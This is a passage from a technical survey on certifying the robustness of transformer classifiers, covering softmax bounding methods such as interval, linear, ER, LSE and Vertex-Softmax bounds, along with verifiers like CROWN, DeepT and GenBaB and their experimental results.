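In the example, every weight lies between 1/(1 + 2e), about 0.155, and e/(e + 2), about 0.576. The lower bound on the output is 0.155 − 0.576 = −0.421.

Each of these limits is exact for a single weight, but no set of scores reaches both at once, because the first weight is lowest when the second score is 1 and the third weight is highest when the second score is 0.

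Separate intervals also leave out the constraint that the weights sum to one. If all three values were 10, the output would always be 10, but the intervals allow anything from 4.66 to 17.28. Adding the constraint restores the exact answer in that case. It does not improve the bound on a₁ − a₃, because the weights (0.155, 0.269, 0.576) already sum to one.

Inside a deep network, intervals also lose the connection between the weights and the input, which linear bounds keep.

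### Chords and tangents

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented what they describe as the first verification method for transformers. They split softmax into simple steps and bound each one with linear functions. The steps are exponentiating each score, adding the exponentials, taking the reciprocal of the sum, and multiplying that reciprocal by one of the exponentials.

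The exponential is convex, so the chord between two points on its curve bounds it from above between those points, and any tangent bounds it from below everywhere. For a score s between 0 and 1, the chord is 1 + 1.718s and the tangent at the midpoint is 0.824 + 1.649s.

The lower bound must stay positive because the sum of the exponentials becomes a denominator. The tangent at a point d is exp(d)(s − d + 1), which is positive at s = l only if d is less than l + 1. Shi and colleagues therefore use the midpoint of the interval or a point just below l + 1, whichever is smaller. This makes the lower bound loose on a wide interval. For a score between 0 and 4, the tangent at 0.99 is only 10.8 at s = 4, where the exponential is 54.6.

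The reciprocal is also convex for positive numbers, so the same method works for it. For the final multiplication, suppose x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. The bounds on their product are

l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y

The lower bound follows from (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 and the upper bound from (x − l_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0. Shi and colleagues use the same two planes to bound the products of queries and keys and the products of attention weights and values.

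Multiplying at the end loosens the bounds because exp(sⱼ) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the weight. In the example, a verifier that kept only an interval for each would allow a numerator of e with a denominator of 3, giving a weight of 0.906 when the true maximum is 0.576. Linear bounds recover some of the lost precision because they express both quantities in terms of the same inputs.

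In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues avoided the multiplication by writing the weight as 1/(1 + Σ exp(sₖ − sⱼ)), where the sum is over all positions k other than j. Wei and colleagues describe two further changes in that method: it makes the tangent parallel to the chord where possible, which minimizes the area between the two lines, and it requires the weights to sum to one, a constraint Shi and colleagues did not use.

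Wei and colleagues combined the advantages of both methods into one pair of linear bounds, which they used as a baseline. In the example, each difference between two scores lies between −1 and 1, so the tangent has to touch the exponential at 0. The resulting lower bound on the denominator falls to 1, while the true minimum is 1.736. The upper bound on the first weight is then 1 at the scores (1, 0, 0), which gives no information because no weight can exceed 1. When all three scores are equal, the upper bound is 0.689, which is looser than the constant bound of 0.576.

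Their tests on random scores showed the same weakness. With 16 scores that could each move by 1 in either direction, the linear upper bound on a small weight was on average at least ten times looser than the constant one. With 128 scores, it was more than 100 times looser. It was tighter than the constant bound when the scores could move by only 0.2. The linear lower bound did much better and was generally tighter than the constant one.

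### Curved bounds from two decompositions

A convex solver can handle any lower bound that is a convex function of the scores and any upper bound that is a concave one, linear or not, because the region between them is convex. Wei and colleagues therefore keep the original curves wherever they have the required curvature and use chords only where they do not.

Let D be the denominator 1 + the sum of exp(sₖ − sⱼ), so that the weight is 1/D, and let p_lo and p_hi be the constant bounds on the weight. The first pair, called ER for "exponential-reciprocal", keeps the decomposition used in the linear bounds:

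- **Lower bound:** replace each exponential in D with its chord, then take the exact reciprocal.
- **Upper bound:** keep D exact and replace the reciprocal with its chord, which gives p_lo + p_hi − p_lo p_hi D.

The second pair, called LSE for "log-sum-exp", starts from the logarithm of the weight, −ln D. This is a concave function of the scores.

- **Lower bound:** divide exp(sⱼ) by the sum of the chords of exp(sₖ) over all positions, including j.
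- **Upper bound:** replace the exponential that turns −ln D back into a weight with its chord, which gives p_lo + (p_hi − p_lo)(−ln D − ln p_lo) / (ln p_hi − ln p_lo).

A variant of the LSE lower bound, LSE\*, first subtracts the score with the highest midpoint from all the others. Most of the exponents are then negative, where the exponential is flatter and the chord fits better. However, the interval for a difference between two scores is usually wider than for either score alone. In the random tests, LSE\* was better when the largest weight averaged more than about 90% of the total, and the plain version was better when it was below about 80%.

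Wei and colleagues proved that the ER bounds are always at least as tight as the linear ones, and that the LSE upper bound is always at least as tight as the ER upper bound. For two scores, a special form of the LSE lower bound is also at least as tight as the ER lower bound. With more scores, either lower bound can be tighter.

The table applies these formulas to the example. The first two columns bound the first weight when all three scores are equal. The last column gives the lower bound on a₁ − a₃ over all allowed scores, found by minimizing the lower bound on a₁ minus the upper bound on a₃.

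| Method | Lower bound on a₁ | Upper bound on a₁ | Lower bound on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | 0.155 | 0.576 | −0.421 |
| Linear bounds at each step | 0.227 | 0.689 | −0.887 |
| ER curves | 0.245 | 0.463 | −0.387 |
| LSE curves | 0.296 | 0.400 | −0.365 |
| True value | 0.333 | 0.333 | −0.364 |

The LSE upper bound roughly halves the error of the ER upper bound here. Wei and colleagues measured nearly the same factor in random tests, regardless of the number of scores. For small weights, the better of the two LSE lower bounds reduced the ER error by a factor of at least 2.5. For a weight close to 1, LSE\* coincided with ER.

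A convex solver can handle these curves but not the rest of the attention head, whose products are not convex. For transformers, Wei and colleagues therefore replaced each curve with its tangent plane at the midpoint of the scores and used the planes in CROWN. The planes are still valid bounds because a tangent plane never rises above a convex lower bound or falls below a concave upper bound. This method uses one linear approximation of the whole softmax instead of one at each step.

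That conversion can remove much of the advantage. In the example, the tangent planes give −0.468 for ER and −0.421 for LSE, so neither improves on separate intervals. The planes are still useful in a network, because CROWN can propagate them back to the input and cancel effects that occur in several places.

### Tests on small attention networks

Wei and colleagues trained three MNIST digit classifiers, each with one attention layer, and tried to verify 500 test images. The table gives the percentage they certified with each set of linear bounds.

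| Network | Perturbation | Linear at each step | ER planes | LSE planes | LSE\* planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4/256 | 74.0 | 83.6 | 79.4 | 84.0 |
| Small | 6/256 | 61.2 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 76.4 |
| Medium | 4/256 | 60.0 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| Medium | 6/256 | 11.0 | 34.2 | 39.4 | 46.0 |
| Large | 4/256 | 42.0 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 70.8 |
| Large | 6/256 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 11.6 |

Changing only the softmax bounds more than quadrupled the medium network's certified rate at the largest perturbation. No single method was best for every image. Over all networks and perturbations, LSE\* certified 2,572 of 4,500 cases, and all four methods together certified 2,628.

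On a network that classifies movie reviews as positive or negative, the gains were much smaller. All four methods certified the same share of reviews at the two smallest perturbations. At the largest, the old linear bounds certified 26.4% of reviews and LSE certified 28.2%. LSE was better than LSE\* on this task.

These networks have very short attention sequences. The small digit classifier and the review classifier reshape a hidden layer of 16 numbers into two positions, and the other two classifiers use four. The results therefore support the new bounds for small softmaxes but are weak evidence about sequences of hundreds of words or image patches.

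### One plane for the whole softmax

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) also argue in *GaLileo* that bounding softmax one step at a time loses the dependence among its inputs. They construct bounding planes for the complete function directly, without first finding a curved bound. This is difficult because an attention weight, as a function of one score, may be convex, concave or neither over the allowed interval, so a method that treated every combination separately would face up to 3ⁿ cases for n scores.

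GaLileo avoids this by choosing the slope for each score independently. The lower plane passes through the corner of the score box where the weight is lowest. For each score, the method uses either the slope of the weight at that corner or its average slope along the edge of the box that starts there, whichever is flatter. In the example, this gives a lower bound of 0.278 on the first weight when the scores are equal, which is between the ER and LSE results.

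The upper plane uses the same rule, starting from the corner where the weight is highest, but the published formula does not always give a valid bound. In the example, the third weight is highest at the scores (0, 0, 1), where it is 0.576. The formula gives slopes of 0.122, 0.122 and 0.243, so the plane falls to 0.089 at the opposite corner, (1, 1, 0), below the true weight of 0.155. The bound fails because each slope describes a change in one score alone, and changing all three together lowers the weight by less than the plane falls.

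The general theorem behind the formula has the same problem. It covers any function that increases with each of its inputs, such as the product xy for numbers between 0 and 1. For this product, it gives the upper bound x + y − 1, which is 0 when x and y are both 0.5, although their product is 0.25. A verifier that used the formula as printed could therefore certify a false property.

Zhang and colleagues report certified radii up to 3.24 times larger than those of Shi and colleagues' method, with similar running times, on movie and business reviews. They also certify perturbations to three or more words at once. The validity of these certificates depends on whether their program uses the formula as published, and according to *Vertex-Softmax* the original code is not publicly available.

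### Solving the softmax step exactly

The methods so far bound each weight and then combine the bounds. *Vertex-Softmax* bounds the weighted sum directly. Given an interval for each of K scores and a fixed coefficient cⱼ for each position, it finds the exact minimum of c₁a₁ + … + c_K a_K. In the example, the coefficients are the values 1, 0 and −1.

Write yⱼ for exp(sⱼ). Each yⱼ then lies between Lⱼ = exp(lⱼ) and Uⱼ = exp(uⱼ), and the quantity to minimize is

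(c₁y₁ + … + c_K y_K) / (y₁ + … + y_K)

This is a linear-fractional function, one linear expression divided by another. To see why its minimum lies at a corner of the box, hold every variable except yᵢ fixed. Let A be the sum of the other terms in the numerator and B the sum of the other terms in the denominator. The derivative with respect to yᵢ is

(cᵢB − A) / (yᵢ + B)²

The numerator does not contain yᵢ, so the derivative never changes sign along the interval. The fraction is therefore monotone in yᵢ, and one end of the interval gives a value at least as low as any point inside it. Starting from a minimum, we can move each variable in turn to such an end without raising the value, so some corner is also a minimum.

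A box with K scores has 2ᴷ corners, but sorting the coefficients rules out almost all of them. Let ρ be the minimum. Since the denominator is positive, multiplying through by it shows that the sum of (cⱼ − ρ)yⱼ is at least 0 everywhere in the box and equals 0 where the minimum is attained. That point therefore minimizes the sum, and since each term depends on a different variable, the terms can be minimized separately. A position whose coefficient is below ρ takes its highest score, and one whose coefficient is above ρ takes its lowest. If a coefficient equals ρ, either score works.

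The value of ρ is unknown at the start, but it only determines where to divide the sorted list. If the coefficients run from smallest to largest, some number m of positions at the front take their highest scores and all the rest take their lowest. Trying every m from 0 to K gives K + 1 candidates. In the example, the sorted order is third position, second position, first position:

| Positions at their highest score | Scores (s₁, s₂, s₃) | Output |
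|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Third | (0, 0, 1) | (1 − e) / (2 + e) = −0.364 |
| Third and second | (0, 1, 1) | (1 − e) / (1 + 2e) = −0.267 |
| All | (1, 1, 1) | 0 |

The minimum is −0.364, compared with −0.421 from separate intervals. To find the maximum, one negates the coefficients, runs the same procedure and negates the result.

With running totals, each candidate takes little computation to evaluate, so most of the theoretical running time goes to sorting, which takes time proportional to K log K. For 128 positions there are 129 candidates instead of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ corners. In tests with up to 16 positions, the result agreed with a search of every corner to within 5 × 10⁻⁷. Subtracting the largest upper score from all the scores before taking exponentials prevents overflow and leaves every candidate unchanged.

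No sound method can compute a tighter bound from the same information, because any bound that depends only on the coefficients and the score intervals must hold for every set of scores in the box, including the set that produces the minimum.

### From one softmax to a class margin

In a real head, the values vary with the input, so the coefficients are not fixed. *Vertex-Softmax* deals with this in a verifier called Vertex-CROWN, which works as follows:

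1. Use CROWN to find an interval for each score.
2. Replace any nonlinear layers after the attention with a linear lower bound on the class margin.
3. Use that bound to find the lowest contribution that each position's value can make to the margin.
4. Treat those lowest contributions as the coefficients and solve the softmax problem exactly for each query position in each head.
5. Add the results to a lower bound on the rest of the margin.

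The third step is sound because attention weights are never negative, so lowering a position's contribution cannot raise the weighted sum.

Vertex-CROWN reduces each softmax to a single number and so loses the softmax's connection to the input, which CROWN's planes preserve. Either method can produce the better bound. For the larger networks, a hybrid computes both bounds and uses the higher bound for each rival class.

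### What the exact step gained

The experiments cover classifiers that split an image into patches and apply one attention layer. In the simpler networks, a linear classifier follows the attention layer. The "full blocks" add a direct path around the attention layer and more nonlinear layers after it. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothing. The last column of the table gives results for Vertex-CROWN on the MNIST networks and for the hybrid on the full blocks.

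| Network | ε | Images counted | CROWN | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | Correctly classified | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.05 | Correctly classified | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | Correctly classified | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| MNIST, ten classes, 16 patches | 0.02 | Correctly classified | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, full block | 0.01 | All | 45.6% | 48.4% |
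| Fashion-MNIST, full block | 0.02 | All | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10 in grey, full block | 0.01 | All | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The MNIST and full-block rates are not directly comparable because the MNIST rates leave out images the network misclassifies, while the full-block rates count them as uncertified. The ten-class MNIST network was 87.5% accurate, so its 12.9% rate corresponds to about 11% of all images. The Fashion-MNIST network was 70.8% accurate, so its 14.0% rate corresponds to about 20% of the images it classifies correctly.

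The improvement is largest when the perturbation makes the score intervals wide and CROWN's softmax bounds very loose. On Fashion-MNIST, the hybrid raised the bound for 31% of the images at a perturbation of 0.01 and for 99.7% at 0.02, though most images were still uncertified at 0.02.

*Vertex-Softmax* also compares the method with stronger verifiers on selected small attention networks. In one group of 24 problems, Vertex-CROWN certified 12, α-CROWN 6, and branch and bound 7 with a limit of ten minutes per problem. Vertex-CROWN took about 0.04 seconds per problem and α-CROWN 1.8 seconds. On a network with a direct path around the attention, α-CROWN certified more than Vertex-CROWN at a perturbation of 0.03 (41.0% against 33.7%) but less at 0.05 (6.7% against 16.3%).

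The speed advantage does not extend to full blocks. On MNIST, the hybrid took about 1.13 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 for CROWN alone. Computing the intervals and coefficients took nearly all of the hybrid's time, while sorting and checking the candidates took only about 0.0002 seconds.

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the main experiments used ordinary floating-point. *Vertex-Softmax* gives a version that rounds every step in the safe direction and tests it on the softmax problem alone. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment at 0.02, no certified margin was between 0 and 0.0001, so rounding is unlikely to have changed those results. The networks are also much simpler than standard transformers, with a single attention block and no layer normalization.

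### What score intervals leave out

In tests on randomly generated attention problems with 128 positions, Wei and colleagues' bounds left an average gap of 0.677 between the certified margin and the lowest margin an attack could find. Solving the softmax step exactly reduced the gap by only about a fifth, to 0.543. Part of the remaining gap may be due to weak attacks, but much of it comes from information the verifier discards before it reaches softmax.

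The lost information includes how the scores vary together. Suppose the three positions in the example have the same key, so every score equals the same number q between 0 and 1. The weights are then always 1/3 and the output is always 0. The score intervals are still [0, 1], so the exact method still returns −0.364.

Bounds on the differences between scores avoid this particular loss. All the differences here are 0, so Wei and colleagues' constant bounds, which accept separate limits on the differences, give weights of exactly 1/3. The proof that Vertex-Softmax is optimal still holds, because the differences contain information that the score intervals do not. Splitting the range of q in half also helps. Each score interval then has length 0.5, and the lower bound rises from −0.364 to −0.178.

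Bounds also become looser when they ignore the link between scores and values. In the previous section's example, the true maximum was 2, but using separate intervals for the score and the value gave a bound of 4.39. Solving softmax exactly does not tighten this bound, because it already uses the true maximum weight. Ataei's conic certificates keep more of the link between scores and values.

Adding separate minima can be too pessimistic, even with perfect information about each softmax, because each query position and head may reach its minimum at a different input.

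*Vertex-Softmax* measured these losses on very small networks with an input perturbation of 0.2. For one attention row, the remaining error was 0.205, of which 0.157 came from bounding the values separately and 0.048 from ignoring how the scores vary together. With two rows, the error was 0.379, including 0.151 from minimizing the rows separately. In a test with ReLU layers after the attention, relaxing those layers alone contributed 0.625.

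## Verifying whole softmax transformers, from small text encoders to vision transformers

Most of the bounds in the previous section apply to a single attention layer. A complete transformer stacks several layers, each of which combines attention heads with normalization and a feed-forward network. In 2020, Shi and colleagues verified text classifiers with up to three such layers. Each layer had four heads, vectors of length 256, and 512 ReLUs at every position. For a text of 32 words, and leaving out normalization, those sizes give the following nonlinear operations in one layer:

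| Operation | Number per layer |
|---|---|
| Query entry times key entry | 262,144 |
| Exponential of a score | 4,096 |
| Reciprocal of a sum of exponentials | 128 |
| Exponential times reciprocal | 4,096 |
| Attention weight times value entry | 262,144 |
| ReLU | 16,384 |

Softmax accounts for only about 1.5% of these operations. The verifier must still process all of them, and any looseness in one step widens the input ranges for the next.

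### From the model file to a verdict

The verifier reads the exported model as a graph of basic operations. It drops the final softmax if the property allows and uses the class margin as the output. For text, the analysis starts after the embedding table, which replaces each word with a trained vector. Words have no intermediate values, so the perturbation applies to the vectors. For images, the step that turns each patch of pixels into a vector is linear, so the verifier can include it and perturb the pixels.

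Suppose the embedding of one word in the text can move anywhere within a distance ε of its original position. The run then goes as follows:

1. Write the queries, keys and values as linear functions of the perturbed embedding. In the first layer this is exact.
2. Bound each product of a query entry and a key entry between two planes, and add the products to bound the scores.
3. Bound the exponentials, their sum, its reciprocal and the final product, using the chords and tangents described earlier.
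4. Bound the products of attention weights and values, and add them up.
5. Continue through the normalization and the feed-forward network, and repeat the process for each further layer.
6. Compute a lower bound on the margin over all allowed embeddings.

A positive lower bound proves the property; otherwise the result is "unknown". The verifier finds the largest radius it can certify by binary search on ε, repeating the run for each value.

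Errors build up in the second step. The largest gap between the two planes around a product equals the width of one factor's range times the width of the other's. If a query entry and a key entry each vary over a range of 0.2, that gap is 0.04. In these models a score adds 64 products and divides by √64, so these gaps alone can put the score's upper and lower bounds 0.32 apart. Doubling both ranges quadruples the gap.

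Depth makes this worse even when only one word varies. In the first layer, both factors vary in 256 of the 262,144 query–key products, the ones that compare the word with itself. But every position attends to that word, so every position's vector varies after the first attention layer, and both factors vary in all 262,144 products in the second.

### Where the memory goes

CROWN starts from a neuron and works backwards, rewriting its bounds in terms of earlier and earlier layers. A forward method starts at the input and expresses each new neuron's bounds directly in terms of the perturbed embeddings.

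Working backwards usually gives tighter bounds because errors can cancel. Suppose a neuron h lies between x and x + 1, and two later neurons a and b both equal h. A forward method records only that a and b each lie between x and x + 1, so it can only bound a − b between −1 and 1. A backward method rewrites a − b as h − h, which is 0.

In attention, however, every position depends on every other, so a backward method needs a matrix of coefficients for each pair of positions. A 256 by 256 matrix of 32-bit numbers takes about 0.26 megabytes. With 32 positions there are 1,024 pairs, so the matrices take about 268 megabytes for a single pair of layers. With 1,024 positions, they would take about 275 gigabytes.

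Shi and colleagues therefore compute bounds forward through attention and backward everywhere else. When the backward pass reaches an attention layer, it substitutes the forward bounds, which are already expressed in terms of the input. This needs one matrix per position instead of one per pair of positions, which reduces memory to 8.4 megabytes in the 32-position example. They compared the three approaches on models a quarter as wide, perturbing one word. The radius is the largest Euclidean distance that the method could certify, averaged over the possible positions of the word.

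| Method | Yelp radius | Yelp time | SST radius | SST time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.599 | 12.4 s | 0.366 | 12.6 s |
| Backward only | 0.947 | 140.4 s | 0.439 | 178.8 s |
| Combined | 0.946 | 26.0 s | 0.439 | 24.3 s |

The Yelp dataset contains business reviews, and SST contains sentences from movie reviews. The combined method was five to seven times faster than the backward method and almost as precise.

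The memory saving depends on few words changing, because the forward matrices need 256 columns for each perturbed word. If all 32 words can change, the matrices are 32 times wider than for one word, and the saving disappears. The number of attention scores also grows with the square of the text length, whichever method the verifier uses.

### Layer normalization

Standard layer normalization subtracts the mean μ of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a trained scale and shift. To bound σ from below, the verifier needs a lower bound on each squared deviation (xᵢ − μ)². If a deviation could be positive or negative, the linear lower bound on its square is 0. If this is true of every entry, only the small constant that designers add to the variance to avoid division by zero keeps the bound on σ above zero. If that constant is 10⁻⁵, the verifier must allow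 for division by about 0.003, and its bounds on the normalized vector become very wide.

Shi and colleagues avoided this by training models that subtract the mean but do not divide by σ. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 91.7% to 91.5% on Yelp and from 83.0% to 83.2% on SST for one-layer models. The average certified radius on Yelp rose from 0.019 to 0.483.

Those two radii are on different scales because the models arrange their embeddings differently. The nearest word that changed the label was on average 15.4 away in the standard model and 1.0 away in the modified model. As a percentage of that distance, the certified radius rose from about 0.1% to 48%, a much larger improvement than in the raw radii. For two-layer models, the percentage rose from about 0.02% to 14%.

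The change helps only people who can train a new model, because a proof about the modified network does not apply to an existing network that divides by σ.

### The first results on sentiment classifiers

Shi and colleagues' main experiments in 2020 used the modified normalization and ten correctly classified test sentences per dataset, each with at most 32 words. They perturbed one word at a time and averaged the results over its possible positions. The table compares their certified radius with the radius from plain intervals and with the distance to the nearest vocabulary word that changes the label.

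| Dataset | Layers | Accuracy | Intervals | Shi and colleagues | Nearest label-changing word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 91.5% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 91.5% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 91.6% | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 83.2% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 83.5% | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | 83.9% | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

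Plain interval bounds are useless beyond one layer. The linear bounds do far better, but on Yelp the certified radius still shrinks almost sevenfold from one layer to three. The distance to the nearest label-changing word stays about the same, which suggests that the bounds get looser with depth rather than that the models get more fragile.

The last column is only an upper bound on the true robustness radius, because a point closer than the nearest label-changing word might also change the label without being the embedding of any word. For the three-layer Yelp model, the true radius could be well below 1.09, and the certified 0.072 may be closer to it than the table implies.

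Certifying several words at once is harder. When two words were perturbed in sentences of at most 16 words, the three-layer models had an average certified radius of 0.035 on Yelp and 0.083 on SST.

A year later, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, presented DeepT, a verifier that represents values with zonotopes. In a zonotope, each quantity is a fixed number plus multiples of shared unknowns. Suppose x = 3 + e and y = 2 − e, where e lies between −1 and 1. Bounding x and y with separate intervals shows only that x + y lies between 3 and 7, but a zonotope keeps track of the shared e, which cancels to give exactly 5.

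An ordinary zonotope limits each unknown separately, so it has to enclose a ball in a box. In 256 dimensions, the corners of that box are 16 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. DeepT's "multi-norm" zonotopes can limit the combined size of a group of unknowns, so they can represent the ball directly. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) attributes DeepT's speed and precision partly to reducing the number of unknowns as they accumulate, and partly to the constraint on the sum of the attention weights from the previous section.

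According to *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, DeepT's certified radii were on average 28 times larger than those of the best earlier method. Like the 2020 work, DeepT was tested on sentiment classification.

### What a ball around a word covers

If a verifier certifies a ball of radius r around the embedding of "good", then replacing "good" with any word whose embedding lies within r of it keeps the label the same. Almost every point in the ball corresponds to no word. The ball may contain no other word's embedding, and then the certificate is correct but covers no change anyone could make to the text.

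*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* searches for the largest ε it can certify and argues that such a result relieves concern about synonym substitutions within the region. This holds for synonyms inside the region, but training places words wherever it helps the task, so a synonym may be far away while a word with a different meaning is close. The certificate also does not cover inserting or deleting a word, because this moves the other words to new positions.

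To certify word substitutions, it makes more sense to start from the list of allowed words and enclose their embeddings. In a two-dimensional example, suppose the original word is at (0, 0) and its two synonyms are at (3, 0) and (0, 0.5). A ball around the original word needs a radius of 3 to include both synonyms, which gives it an area of about 28. The smallest axis-aligned box that contains all three points has an area of 1.5 and gives the verifier much narrower ranges to work with.

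Bonaert and colleagues certified long texts in which every word could be replaced by any of its synonyms. They report a high success rate on texts where checking each combination would take 100 to 1,000 times longer than certification. If ten words in a sentence have five synonyms each, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, versions of it, which would take about 17 hours to check at 1,000 per second. When there are few combinations, checking them all is better because it is exact.

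Balls around word embeddings can still show which words a model is sensitive to. Shi and colleagues divided each word's certified radius by the length of its embedding and treated the word with the smallest result as the most important. Human ratings in SST give each word a strength from 0 (neutral) to 2 (most positive or negative). Over 100 sentences, the words this method ranked most important had an average strength of 0.57, compared with 0.47 for those ranked most important by gradients. The words it ranked least important averaged 0.01, compared with 0.40 for gradients.

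### Branch and bound beyond ReLU

Until recently, most verifiers that used branch and bound could split only at ReLUs. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends branch and bound to any operation that bound propagation can handle, including the products, exponentials and divisions in a transformer. The method, GenBaB, is now part of α,β-CROWN.

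GenBaB splits the range of a scalar input to a nonlinear operation. In attention, this input might be one entry of a query, a score, or the sum of the exponentials. If several operations share the input, a single split tightens the bounds on all of them.

For ReLU, the only sensible place to split is 0. For a curved function, GenBaB searches for the point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. For the exponential between 0 and 2, with the chord as the upper line and the midpoint tangent as the lower line, splitting in the middle reduces the area from 2.95 to 0.78. Splitting at the best point, about 1.16, reduces it only slightly further, to 0.72.

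GenBaB computes the best splitting points in advance for ranges between −5 and 5 and stores them in a table. This is done once per model and took 746 seconds for a vision transformer. A table for products takes up about 800 megabytes. During verification, GenBaB looks up the nearest stored range, and splits in the middle if the table has no valid point.

Choosing which number to split is harder because a network contains thousands of candidates, and computing a full bound for each would take too long. During the first run, GenBaB saves linear bounds on every candidate in terms of the input. To estimate the effect of a split, it recalculates only the operations directly after that number, then uses the saved bounds to express the result in terms of the input. A poor estimate wastes time but can't cause a false proof, because GenBaB computes a full bound after every split.

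After a split, GenBaB does not recompute the ranges of the other values in the network. This keeps the computation per step low, but it also means that a split in an early layer does not narrow the score ranges in later layers.

The method also improves the planes around a product. Besides the pair given in the previous section, there is a second pair that touches the product at the opposite corners, such as

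xy ≥ u_y x + u_x y − u_x u_y

Any weighted average of the two lower planes is also a valid lower plane, and the same holds for the upper planes. GenBaB optimizes the weights to tighten the bound on the final margin, rather than fixing them to suit the product alone.

### Results on vision transformers

Shi, Jin and colleagues trained four small vision transformers on CIFAR-10. They used adversarial training because verification would otherwise have required a much smaller perturbation. Each pixel value could change by up to 1/255. They removed images that plain CROWN could verify or that were successfully attacked, then kept at most 100 of the rest per model. The time limit was 300 seconds per image. The table gives the number of images verified.

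| Layers and heads | Images kept | DeepT | α,β-CROWN without splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |
| Total | 300 | 2 | 22 | 235 | 242 |

Branch and bound raised the total from 22 to 242. But splitting only the ReLUs in the feed-forward layers reached 235, so also splitting everything else, including the operations inside softmax, added seven images.

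This bears on the disagreement about what makes transformers hard to verify, because in these models neither softmax nor the products were the main obstacle that splitting could remove. One reason may be the small perturbation, which keeps the score ranges narrow and the softmax bounds fairly tight. Another is that only for ReLUs does splitting remove the relaxation error completely. Relaxing the ReLU layers also worsened the results in the test at the end of the previous section.

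The same method has been tried on the three MNIST attention networks that Wei and colleagues trained, this time on 500 images without the filter. At a perturbation of 0.02, the counts were:

| Network | Wei and colleagues' bounds | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB | Images that survived an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 406 | 444 | 450 | 463 |
| Medium | 358 | 388 | 455 | 479 |
| Large | 206 | 176 | 232 | 482 |

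On the large network, better softmax bounds beat α,β-CROWN when neither used splitting. GenBaB beat both but left more than half of the surviving images undecided. GenBaB does not use Wei and colleagues' bounds, but Shi, Jin and colleagues note that its splitting could be combined with better relaxations.

### How a result can mislead

**Filtered images.** Filtering out easy and impossible cases is a reasonable way to compare methods, but the resulting percentage is not a certified rate for the dataset. Suppose CROWN verifies 500 of 1,000 images, an attack breaks 300, and 200 remain. A new method that verifies 160 of those scores 80% on the filtered set but 66% overall, counting the 500 that CROWN verified. An older method that verifies 14 scores 7% on the filtered set and 51.4% overall, so the filter makes the gap between the methods look much wider.

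Filtered results also can't be compared between models, because each model has its own set of leftover images. Without splitting, α,β-CROWN verified 11 of 72 images for a two-layer vision transformer and 1 of 67 for the one-layer version with the same number of heads, but this doesn't mean that the deeper model is easier to verify.

Leaving out timeouts inflates a verifier's certified rate. If a verifier proves 30 of 100 properties, refutes 10 and runs out of time on 60, its certified rate is 30%, but excluding the timeouts would raise it to 75%. *Vertex-Softmax* counts timeouts, memory failures and internal errors as uncertified in its comparison with branch and bound. A report also has to state the time limit, because a longer one may settle more cases. *VNN-COMP 2023 Report* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) includes the time limit in its definition of a competition instance, along with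 the network and the property.

A result for a transformer may depend on simplified normalization, as in the 2020 experiments, which left out the division by the standard deviation. The vision transformers of Shi, Jin and colleagues seem to keep this division, since their listed operations include squares and square roots. A radius in embedding space also means little, and cannot be compared with other radii, without some measure of how far apart the words are.

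A verifier should never prove more properties than survive an attack. Shi, Jin and colleagues point to an earlier result for a sigmoid network that reported 96 of 100 images as verified, although an attack had found counterexamples for eight. If both used the same images and settings, at least four of the proofs were wrong. An attack can expose such errors only when it finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* notes that benchmarks usually have no known answer for the hardest cases, where no attack succeeds and only one verifier claims a proof, and it provides test problems designed to check whether verifiers are sound.

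### How far these models are from deployed ones

The three-layer text classifiers have about 1.6 million weights, not counting the embeddings, and were tested on inputs of at most 32 words. Shi and colleagues did not try BERT, a widely used text encoder, because they considered large pretrained models too hard to verify tightly. GPT-2 small has about 85 million weights in its 12 blocks and accepts up to 1,024 tokens. At that length, each layer multiplies about 400 million pairs of query and key entries, more than 1,500 times as many as in the table at the start of this section. Current language models are thousands of times larger than GPT-2 small.

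The vision transformers above have one or two layers, while the standard ImageNet version has 12 and divides each photograph into 196 patches. The MNIST networks in *Vertex-Softmax* had at most 49 patches. On that paper's small attention models, branch and bound typically took 268 to 395 seconds per problem, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for CROWN.

The verified models are also classifiers that produce one answer from a fixed input. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* considers only encoders, the type of transformer used for such tasks. A chatbot adds each token it generates to its own input, so a proof about the next token does not cover the rest of the reply. To cover it all, a verifier would have to follow every sequence of tokens that the perturbation might cause.

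## Replacing softmax with sparsemax or entmax

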